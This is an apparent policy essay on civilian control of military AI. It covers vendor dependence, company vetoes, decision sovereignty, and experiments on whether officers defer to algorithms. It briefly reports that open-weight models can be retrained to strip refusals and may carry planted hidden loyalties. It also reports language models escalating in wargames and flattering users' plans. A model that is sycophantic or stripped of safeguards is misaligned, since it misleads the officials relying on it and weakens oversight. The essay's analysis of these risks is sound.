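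The Pentagon spends far more on traditional arms makers than on AI firms. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) counted more than $5.8 billion in Pentagon funds earmarked for nine notable AI firms in the last fiscal year, about 0.6 percent of a budget of nearly $1 trillion. The five largest traditional arms makers, among them Lockheed Martin and Boeing, receive about a third of the department's contract obligations. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) gave the four AI labs awards capped at $200 million each.

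These sums show how little AI companies need the Pentagon, though they might also suggest that the companies have little influence. Lauren Dailey, who used to buy technology for the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, said in 2021 that the department was "not even an important minority buyer" there. Palantir is an exception, since it has sought the military's business from the start. Its revenue from defense contracts grew by an average of 50 percent a year over the past decade.

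Kris reports that private employers now have leading experts in nearly every major branch of intelligence, and quotes the director of national intelligence as acknowledging in 2024 that companies had skills the government could not get. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues note that armed forces around the world worry that they lack the expertise to update their doctrine and rules. The US Army responded in 2025 by commissioning four technology executives as officers in a unit called Detachment 201. An amended OpenAI contract from February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands.

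The companies also try to influence Congress, as military officers long have. The nine firms in the Bulletin's count spent about $7.7 million on defense lobbying, compared with $650,000 a decade earlier, though the traditional arms makers still spend far more. Congress may not see clearly what the Pentagon is buying. The Pentagon now prefers to buy software through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most contracting rules. It made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, when they totaled $18 billion. Its inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the Pentagon did not know how many of these agreements it had.

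### Maven, Starlink and Microsoft

In three well-known cases, a company limited what an armed force could do with its technology. The companies had different powers and got different results.

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to analyze drone video with software, and Google was its main industrial partner. After thousands of its employees protested, Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its contract. The project continued without Google. Palantir took over the work, and Amazon, Microsoft and others joined. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir now owns the Maven Smart System, although taxpayers paid for its development, and licenses it to the US military and its allies. Palantir was more willing than Google to do the work and has proved harder to replace. Google dropped its own ban on weapons work in 2025.

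In September 2022 Ukraine tried to attack Russian warships near Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive sea drones steered through Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Starlink did not cover the area. Ukraine's elected government had full authority over its navy, but it needed Musk to switch on the coverage. Ukrainian officials asked him to, and he refused, explaining later that SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off existing coverage, but later corrected this. Musk also said that he would have obeyed an order from the American president but never received one.

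Microsoft had the most direct control. In August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of a vast number of Palestinian phone calls. After examining its business records, Microsoft announced on September 25 that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data center by then. Kris notes that President Trump later criticized the decision.

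Of the three companies, Starlink had the greatest effect on a military operation, because Ukraine had no second satellite network to turn to that night. Google never switched off a running service, and the Pentagon found another contractor. Microsoft could switch one off, but the Israeli unit could move its files. Starlink isn't an AI system, so its case shows only what a company can do when its customer has no alternative. All three cases became famous because a company refused, so they offer little evidence of the influence companies ordinarily have when they cooperate.

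### Epistemic delegation

A supplier can influence a war without refusing anything, by shaping the information a military relies on. Small Wars Journal's *Epistemic Delegation* (2026) defines its title term as a state's reliance on private systems to produce, organize and interpret the knowledge behind its military decisions. Earlier arguments about contractors were about states delegating tasks such as guarding a convoy or training an allied army. In epistemic delegation, the state hands over part of the work of gathering and interpreting information.

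The article's main example is Palantir's work in Ukraine. The company's platform combines satellite images, drone video, radar and reports from the ground, so its design affects what information appears. It then helps determine which targets look urgent. Legislators and auditors can learn that the army uses the platform and still be unable to find out how it weighed one source against another. As the army builds its routines around the platform, both governments grow reluctant to impose limits that might hurt performance in battle.

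Annett and Giordano made a similar argument about software that filters a commander's options. The article adds the issue of ownership. A minister can order a military staff to explain how it filtered the options, but a company can answer that its method is a trade secret. The article also distinguishes between two kinds of transparency, since a platform can give commanders a much clearer view of the battlefield and still leave everyone outside the headquarters less able to tell how that view was produced.

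The article gives no example of Palantir's ranking leading Ukraine to a decision it would otherwise have avoided. It also concedes that such platforms may keep better records than the scattered intelligence work they replace. Its argument about dependence is more convincing because it requires only that overseers respond to ordinary incentives, such as not wanting to be the official who suspended the targeting system during an offensive.

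The proposed remedies are modest. Governments would preserve logs, name the people who may challenge or override an output, and apply stricter rules to systems that rank threats than to those that manage supplies. A log of what the software left out, such as the coastal battery in the earlier example, would help a defense secretary only if the contract let his staff read it without the supplier's permission.

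### Arms makers had secrets too

The military depended on a small number of companies with more expertise than its civilian leaders long before AI. Lockheed Martin knows more about the F-35 fighter than any defense secretary, and the Pentagon has struggled for years to obtain the technical data it needs to maintain the aircraft without the company. One shipyard builds all of America's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. After the Cold War, mergers reduced the main arms makers from more than 75 firms to five. The market for AI models is fairly competitive by that standard.

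AI companies have different customers from arms makers. Arms makers earn their money from the US government and the foreign armies it approves, as Kris observes, so they have good reason to keep the government happy. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) similarly contrasts AI with stealth and satellite navigation. The Pentagon was the only or the main customer for those technologies, but it has to compete with private businesses for AI. A company that sells mostly to civilians can survive losing a defense contract, and keeping one may drive away customers or engineers.

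Kris also notes a shift from selling products to providing services. A tank's maker can't alter the gunsight from headquarters a year after delivery, while a company that hosts a model can change it every week. The difference is one of degree, since modern fighter jets also need software updates.

General-purpose models also make it harder to exercise control through design, as Santoro and others want to do. For a new missile, the Pentagon writes the requirements before engineers start work. With a language model, the company has largely settled the model's behavior before the Pentagon gets it, and did so with millions of civilian users in mind. The Pentagon can ask for changes and run its own tests, but it doesn't write the original requirements.

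These companies also carry people's messages, news and private documents, so a government that can force them to obey gains power far beyond the armed forces. Kris worries about this as much as he worries about companies vetoing military operations. He cites American officials taking equity stakes in firms and using regulation to reward allies and punish opponents. Suppliers that cannot refuse the president make presidential control of the military more secure, but their obedience may also put everyone else in more danger.

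The companies' veto power also looks weaker in practice than in theory. When Google left Maven, competitors took its place. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over usage limits in early 2026, OpenAI signed a deal for classified networks within days. The critics have a stronger case about knowledge, because a new supplier also keeps information about its systems secret.

### Decision sovereignty

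If the trouble comes from being hard to replace, governments could build their systems so that any model can be replaced. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, offer the most detailed version of this idea. They define decision sovereignty as a state's control over six parts of a decision that AI supports:

- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model or reviewer handles each task
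- which version runs, and when it changes
- what the system refuses, and when it calls in a person
- what the logs record and who can review them
- who gives final approval

A person can approve every strike and still lack decision sovereignty, because a supplier can determine which options its model offers her and which requests it refuses. But an army that controls everything around the commercial models it uses can keep its sovereignty, even if it relies on them heavily.

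In the design that Wei and Shu propose, commercial models analyze data and return their results in a common format. Government-owned software assigns tasks to the models, applies the government's limits, sends doubtful cases to people and keeps the records. No model's output can set off an attack by itself. If a company withdraws, engineers plug in another model, and the rules and records stay in place. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, ended its service or failed certification.

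The test is good, but the design is untried. Wei and Shu present no experiments, and they withhold their internal methods as trade secrets, which seems inconsistent with a plan to free governments from suppliers' secrets. Models are also less interchangeable than their common format suggests. If two models classify the same 400 possible missile sites and agree on 95 percent of them, replacing one model with the other changes the answer for 20 sites, and someone has to identify those sites before the next strike.

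A larger gap for civilian control is that Wei and Shu would give authority to a state "or authorized military institution," as if these were the same. If a military command owns the layer that sets the limits and keeps the logs, officers gain whatever control the supplier loses. The secretary is better off only if his own staff can read and change those limits.

### Eight companies on the classified networks

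On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced that it would let several companies deploy AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Oracle joined a few hours after the other seven, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). One stated aim is to prevent "vendor lock," in which a customer cannot afford to leave a supplier.

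Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has said that relying on a single model was a mistake whatever one thought of Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. The Pentagon had to find out how replaceable the model was after it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose product could endanger national security systems. A federal appeals court let the exclusion stand in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael's estimate on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. The work on Maven had moved months earlier.

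So replacing a model built into many systems took somewhat more than six months, part of it during a war. Michael said the move had "been great," but he has an obvious interest in describing it as a success. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home equaled four hours on government systems. But the official blamed missing features in the government's platform, such as the ability to build agents, so the complaint is weak evidence about the replacement models.

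Ordinary staff also have more choice. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, at the end of August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

The Chinese analysis *Drawing the Line* (Fudan University, 2026) explains that the Pentagon gains from having several suppliers because no single company can then easily enforce its own usage policy, and the effective limits move into government contracts and network rules. Google's reported contract fits this account because it gives Google no veto over lawful operations, although it contains language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human control.

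The eight companies cannot all replace one another, however. NVIDIA mainly makes chips, while Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle mainly rent out computing power. If one company failed, several others might be in difficulty too. Suppliers could also agree on the same limits. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and about 100 at OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to stand together against the Pentagon's demands. Their leaders signed agreements with the Pentagon anyway. Still, buying from many companies protects the Pentagon only while those companies keep competing.

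Palantir's position may matter more than those of the eight, though it isn't among them. Engineers replaced the language model inside Palantir's Maven platform but kept the platform itself. Maven holds the data, connects the tools and presents the results, which is much of what Wei and Shu want the state to own. Replacing it would mean rebuilding the way many headquarters work. Toh and Mullins report that reliance on a single vendor has already left parts of the military with little freedom to switch to better or safer platforms.

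### Open weights

A company that releases an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine the model's behavior, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. A government can keep using the same version for years, and the developer can't withdraw it. Engineers can also retrain the copy to remove most refusals. This suits an army that finds refusals a nuisance, but it worries people who fear AI-enabled coups.

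Once Meta had openly released its Llama model, it could no longer control how others used it. Researchers with ties to the Chinese army used Llama to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could only object. The American company Scale AI adapted the same family of models into Defense Llama, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues list as a demonstrated system for command and targeting work.

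A government that holds a model's weights still can't learn from them what it most needs to know, which is what data the developer used and whether someone planted a hidden loyalty. Any flaw in the original will also be in every copy. Open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones, and some of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, whose products the Pentagon has good reason to avoid. A government can get part of the same benefit from a closed model if its contract requires the supplier to install a fixed version on a government network and lets the government keep using it.

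### People who can question the supplier

Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own capacity, starting with the data that models learn from and turn into intelligence. They accept that this will be slow and expensive at first, and they don't want the Pentagon to stop buying commercial technology. Of all the remedies, capable staff do the most to narrow the gap in knowledge. They could rerun a company's tests, notice when an update changes the results, and tell a secretary which settings have political consequences.

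Such a staff could do its job without building a leading model. McNamara's analysts could tell when the Air Force's case for a bomber was weak, though they had never designed one. A few hundred people who can test models might be enough, although nobody seems to have published a serious estimate. Some would have to work for the secretary and some for Congress, since experts who worked only in the commands would mainly strengthen the officers. Congress once had advisers of this kind in its Office of Technology Assessment, which it closed in 1995.

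The Pentagon has difficulty keeping experts who can question AI companies, because their experience also makes them valuable to those companies, which pay far more. People who move from industry into government bring divided interests along with their knowledge. The Bulletin notes that Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, cofounded a private equity firm that invests heavily in companies with Pentagon contracts. His office can waive the senior review of autonomous weapons.

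Kris would go further if a company became essential. Congress could let the government fund alternative suppliers under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry toward national defense. In an extreme case, Congress could regulate the company as a public utility, as it once did with AT&T. Utility regulation would make the company answerable to the government, but it might discourage the competition that now keeps suppliers replaceable.

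### Buyers abroad

Most countries cannot train a leading model. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Code, Command, and Conflict* that smaller states cannot afford the skilled people, chips and data, so their easiest way to get a model is to license one from a foreign company. NATO itself bought the Maven Smart System in 2025.

These buyers depend on both the supplier and its government. The United States can designate a company a security risk, sue it, regulate it or threaten to take its business elsewhere. A small European country can do little of this to an American company, and Washington may restrict the company's exports regardless of the contract. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes the choice between American and Chinese technology as a choice between degrees of dependence. Using several suppliers reduces the risk from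 any one of them but makes it harder to establish who is responsible when something fails. The location of data centers also matters. During the war with Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that served customers from many countries.

Britain has been unusually open about the problem. The head of its foreign intelligence service warned in December 2025 that control over advanced technologies was passing "from states to corporations, and sometimes to individuals." Britain's procurement rules now call for suppliers to support a system throughout its life. This addresses the risk that a supplier will withdraw its support, but not the government's reliance on what the supplier knows.

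China has largely avoided dependence on companies that can refuse to cooperate. Its laws compel domestic firms to assist state security agencies on request, so a Chinese lab could hardly refuse as Google did in 2018. China has less computing power, however. Its companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. To get the same assurance from its suppliers, a democracy would need similar powers over them, and the companies would then have little protection against a leader who used those powers for other purposes.

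## Do officers and officials defer to algorithms?

People who fear that military software will weaken civilian control assume that its users will scrutinize its advice less than they would a colleague's. Psychologists study this algorithmic deference as automation bias. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software raised no alarm. Other people reject a program's advice even when its record is better than their own, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

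In experiments from 2025 and 2026, military personnel deferred to algorithms less than most writers on military AI had expected, but hardly anyone has tested the civilians who supervise them.

### Israeli personnel and a copy of a targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran the largest of these experiments, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, and published it in the Journal of Conflict Resolution as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a close copy of a real decision-support system for targeting and asked participants whether they would approve particular strikes. They told some participants that the intelligence came from human analysts and others that it came from the software.

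*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports two experiments. In the first, participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from people than when it came from AI, and the gap was especially clear when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared in the second experiment, which gave participants more detail about the underlying intelligence. Neither experiment showed automation bias. Shereshevsky says that legal scholars have repeated the assumption of deference so often, with so little evidence, that it risks becoming conventional wisdom. He also cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

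People's willingness to approve a strike doesn't show how well they can spot a bad one, because someone who trusts software less may reject its good and bad recommendations alike. The researchers believe the added detail made people evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully, and it may have. But approvals would also rise if the detail merely made a recommendation look well founded.

In a comment on *AI for Military Support*, a blog post about the experiment (Schneier 2026), a reader who had gone through the paper's tables reported that men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful toward the enemy approved more strikes.

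### West Point cadets and wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?*, by Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin, reports an experiment that directly measured how often people accept wrong advice from a machine. In May 2025, the researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings and tail of a pictured aircraft whether it was friendly or hostile. A supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and the cadets could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the opinion was right.

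The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or younger who had done the same task in an earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, the picture showed everything needed for a correct answer. When the AI gave advice in these rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer because of it 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. But the AI was right about half the time, and in those rounds its advice could not have led anyone to a wrong answer. Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that about 8 percent of cadets and 18 percent of the public switched to a wrong answer.

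The cadets may have deferred less partly because they were better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap in deference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five pictures are a rough measure of skill. The public had also done the task in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

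The researchers also report algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of these rounds in both groups, which would make it far more common than deference. This figure is probably misleading, because they counted anyone who did not switch after correct advice, apparently including people whose first answer was already correct. The cadets' percentages cover 516 rounds, about as many as the experiment would produce if the researchers left none out. The AI was right in roughly 260 of those rounds, and the researchers classed 229 of them as aversion. In most of those 229, the cadet's first answer was probably already correct.

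The cadets treated AI and human advisers much the same, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" as when they were told its testing was still under way. The researchers see this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in real life if the claim were true. But in the experiment, the supposedly well-tested adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. The cadets were deferring to a claim about testing, so a supplier or program office that makes such claims can influence what officers accept.

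### A little knowledge

The 702 members of the public came from an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024. It covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Sweden, though in China and Russia only city dwellers took part. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew the least about AI were the most averse to the algorithm's advice, people who knew a little were the most inclined to defer to it, and those who knew more fell in between.

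If politicians follow the same pattern, a minister who has had one or two briefings on AI may defer more than one who knows nothing about it. However, the experiment is a weak guide to how real experts behave, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of its factual questions about AI correctly.

### When people can see for themselves

In 2024 Australian researchers put people in simulated battlefield situations where they had to decide whether to shoot. For some participants, software labeled what appeared on the screen, for example as a person or a vehicle. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports that the labels made no significant difference, for better or worse, in simple situations where participants trusted their own eyes. The Australian Army Research Centre concluded that researchers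 should not assume people always take such data into account.

This finding and the West Point result both come from tasks where people could check the answer by looking. A defense secretary given a list of 60 targets cannot check them that way, and neither can most of the officers who brief him.

Studies outside the military have found people relying on AI both too little and too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites one study in which judges ignored bail recommendations that would have helped them, and another in which physicians gave up correct diagnoses to match an AI's. It also cites a review of many such studies, which found that people more often rely on AI too little than too much, though this varies with the setting.

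### Officers who use what they do not trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces draw their future generals and admirals. The survey, reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko 2023), varied whether AI helped with battlefield or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine supervised it. When AI helped with strategic decisions, officers' trust was 18.8 percent lower than in a baseline group if a machine supervised the AI and 10.5 percent lower if a human did.

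When a machine supervised battlefield decisions, the officers in Lushenko's sample supported adopting the technology more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare they would not prefer. His sample does not represent the whole military, but the finding complicates the usual assumption that officers defer to machines because they trust them. An officer may also pass on a machine's advice because his service has committed itself to the system. A defense secretary who hears only the recommendation will not know that the officer doubts it.

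In another survey from the same month, each officer rated nine imaginary AI technologies that differed in features such as accuracy, autonomy and civilian deaths. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports trust on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
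| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Officers also trusted AI more when international or American rules governed it. Those who favored congressional approval for military AI trusted it more too, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. Lushenko interprets this link as a sign of respect for political authority and adds that approval may protect commanders from blame when something goes wrong.

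He presents these results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions. But the survey asked officers to imagine the Army using a new technology in a large war, which is a different situation from a president's advisers weighing a recommendation. Officers who say in a survey that they want human oversight may also behave differently after three nights without sleep.

### Language models as advisers

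The adviser in the West Point experiment answered only "friend" or "foe," whereas a language model writes fluent paragraphs and replies to objections. Experiments on officers and officials who take advice from language models are hard to find. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, worried about these models in 2023 because of people's "natural proclivity to believe things that speak authoritatively," according to Public Citizen.

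Recent research on chatbot users partly supports his worry. According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, researchers at Wharton found in January 2026 that people spent less and less time checking a model's answers and relied on its judgment even when they knew it was wrong. They called this "cognitive surrender." A Princeton paper the following month found that a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with users made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

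Models that tend to agree with their users create a problem that the aircraft experiment could not detect. An official who asks such a model to test his favorite plan may get a polished defense of it instead. He is then deferring to his own view, and he may question his officers less because he thinks he already has a second opinion.

Deference to language models is also harder to measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that the models' answers can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. If a ten-page plan contains one false date and one doubtful assumption, a reader's decision to accept it can't be classed simply as deference or good judgment. The Pentagon could learn something by studying its own users, but Washington Technology found little evidence in March 2026 that it was monitoring how the tools affected them.

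### Experts and models in wargames

Several wargames have compared experts' choices with those of language models. The most careful of these, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), had 214 national security experts play in 48 teams. Each team advised the president in a crisis between American warships and Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models played the same game separately. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

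The game tested whether experts pay attention to the quality of a machine. It did not measure deference, because the models never advised the experts. The researchers told some teams that a new AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate, and they also varied how well its crew was trained. Neither accuracy nor training had a detectable effect on the teams' recommendations, though with only 48 teams, the game could have missed a modest effect. Still, the experts showed no sign of the cadets' sensitivity to testing.

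The models also responded oddly to political direction. The president in the game gave three priorities, in order: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation. When the researchers added these priorities to the models' instructions, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often and GPT-4 became less likely to hold fire. A staff that relied on such a model could unintentionally turn a president's request for restraint into more aggressive advice. These models are long out of date, so the effects may be gone, but a staff would have to check each new model for them.

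Not all newer models are cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. War on the Rocks objects that such games provide little evidence about nuclear conflicts that humans control. But the games do suggest a risk of deference, since an official who uncritically accepts a model's advice may never consider backing down if the model never recommends it.

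### Patriot and the Vincennes

The Patriot accidents of 2003 are among the best-documented cases of military deference to a machine. The air-defense system misidentified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 as missiles, and the batteries shot both down, killing three airmen. A British board of inquiry investigated the Tornado's loss, and a Pentagon Defense Science Board task force later found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

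The crews were doing roughly what the Army had taught them to do. *What is Human in Judgment?* argues more generally that if an organization's procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the leaders who wrote the procedures and not with operator bias. Civilians have more power over procedures than over operators' biases, because a secretary can order the Army to change its training.

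People can also cause a disaster by rejecting a machine's output. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

### Reports on Israeli targeting

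The evidence from Gaza is more recent and much less certain. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. According to Responsible Statecraft, the magazine also reported that the rules allowed officers to kill up to 20 civilians for each junior Hamas operative.

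The Israeli military disputed this account. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE maintains that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force, but that rule does not specify how carefully the commander must think. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites later reporting by the Washington Post and concludes that the early claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. It argues that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Neither account is based on public records of how long officers took or how many targets they rejected, so outsiders cannot establish how much officers deferred to Lavender.

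If the magazine was right, its account is hard to reconcile with the aversion found in the Israeli experiment. One commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether participants were more careful because they knew researchers were watching. The participants also had no commander demanding more targets. People who distrust software in an experiment may still approve its recommendations quickly when their superiors expect them to.

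Even officers who distrust software may approve far more strikes because of it. In Shereshevsky's hypothetical example, human analysts find 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day. If officers approved 80 percent of the analysts' targets but only 40 percent of the system's, they would approve 80 strikes a year with the analysts and 7,300 with the system. He considers this increase a more serious danger than deference, though his argument is theoretical and not based on data. Civilian overseers therefore can't assume that officers who reject most of a system's targets are using force with restraint.

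### When accepting the advice is right

Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn (2025) uses this example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* to argue that putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself make the machine safer.

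Suppose a program makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 10 are wrong. An officer who accepts them all makes 10 errors. A more skeptical officer catches 6 of the wrong ones but also overrules 9 of the 90 that were right. She makes 13 errors, 4 that she missed and 9 that she introduced. If the program improves until only 2 recommendations in 100 are wrong, and she reviews them with the same skill, her scrutiny looks worse still:

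| | 10 in 100 wrong | 2 in 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept everything** | 10 errors | 2 errors |
| **Skeptical review** | 13 errors | 10.6 errors on average |

This count treats all errors as equally bad. If every recommendation is to strike, accepting a wrong one may kill innocent people, while rejecting a right one lets a real target escape. In the first case, the skeptical officer prevents 6 wrongful strikes but also causes 9 missed targets. Her review is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed target. With the better program, it would have to be about eight times as bad. Santoro's white vans involve the same kind of trade-off, and civilians should decide how to weigh the two errors before they decide how much human review to require.

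A system's good record can also weaken people's skill at reviewing its output. Annett and Giordano argue that people question a system less as it keeps performing well. They give no data, but a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people followed wrong advice more often when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted a missile warning in 1983, knew his system was new and untested. An officer has less reason to doubt a system that has been right for two years.

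### The civilian missing from the experiments

Most of these studies test whether a person accepts advice from a machine. But a defense secretary usually gets a recommendation from an officer, who mentions that the software's output supports it. The secretary may defer to the officer's military status, the software, both or neither.

The experiments on officers allow opposite guesses about how a civilian secretary would respond to advice from software. If civilians resemble the Israeli participants, they will be warier of such advice, as Risa Brooks predicted. But the Israelis' wariness disappeared once they saw more detail, and an officer briefing a secretary will normally provide plenty of it. Civilians could then still find the advice too hard to refuse, as Echevarria predicted.

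Research on the top level of government has touched on this question but not tested it. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) argue that AI could change the speed of decisions, leaders' perceptions and groupthink among a president's advisers, but they did not run an experiment. In the game by Lamparth and colleagues, experts advised a fictional president, but the script had him use the new AI weapon whatever they recommended.

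A direct test would need people who have held civilian posts in defense, or who work for the officials and members of Congress who oversee it. Such people are hard to recruit, but CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* drew on crisis games whose players had at least ten years of national security experience. Each participant would play the secretary and hear an officer recommend a plan. Half would hear that the staff had chosen the plan through ordinary analysis, and half that an AI system had also analyzed the options and supported it. The rest of the briefing would be identical.

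Some of the plans would contain a planted flaw, such as the assumption that a neighboring country will stay neutral when a cable in the participant's folder suggests otherwise. Researchers would count how many questions participants asked, how often they found the flaw, and how often they rejected sound plans. If Echevarria is right, participants who hear about the AI should ask fewer questions and miss more flaws, but if Brooks is right, they should reject more plans, including sound ones. In another version, a civilian aide would present the plan, to help distinguish deference to software from deference to military officers.

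Suppose participants find the flaw 50 percent of the time after an ordinary briefing and 35 percent of the time after one that cites AI. The experiment would then need about 170 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is about 340 in all, compared with the 214 experts in the Taiwan game, though fewer would be enough if each person judged several plans. Before they see the flawed plan, participants should also work with the system for a while and watch it get many easier cases right, because a secretary will seldom use such software for the first time in a crisis.

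## Can civilians check a military AI system before it is used?

A defense secretary who approves a weapon or signs a software contract is relying on a prediction of how the system will behave later. Tests are the main way to make that prediction more accurate. If test results are a poor guide to how the system behaves in war, civilians have little influence over that behavior through design and procurement.

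Tests reveal more about some systems than others. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, examine military systems by type and warn that a criticism of one type may not apply to another. A program that labels ships in photographs has a narrow task with right answers, while a language model that drafts plans may receive almost any request. The same arithmetic applies to both, but the ship program comes much closer to meeting the arithmetic's conditions.

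### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose engineers run a targeting program 300 times without a failure. The true failure rate may be zero, or it may be a small number that 300 trials happened to miss. If the program fails with probability p each time, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that would make such a run less than 5 percent likely. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

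(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a program completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1 percent, or 100 failures in 10,000 uses. To lower the bound to one failure in 10,000 uses, engineers need 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure in the original 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

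Engineers can easily collect enough trials for some software. They can run an image-recognition program on a million stored pictures overnight, though they can afford to fire only a few interceptor missiles. Making the trials resemble actual use is much harder. A system that never failed in desert trials could still fail often in cities. The trials also have to differ from one another, since 300 pictures of the same tank in the same field are closer to one trial than to 300.

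An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for the conditions that cause failures, whereas the rule treats failures as chance events. If a certain camouflage pattern fools the program but appears in only one test picture in 10,000, the program will do very well in testing and then fail when the enemy paints that pattern on every truck.

### Why language models are harder to test

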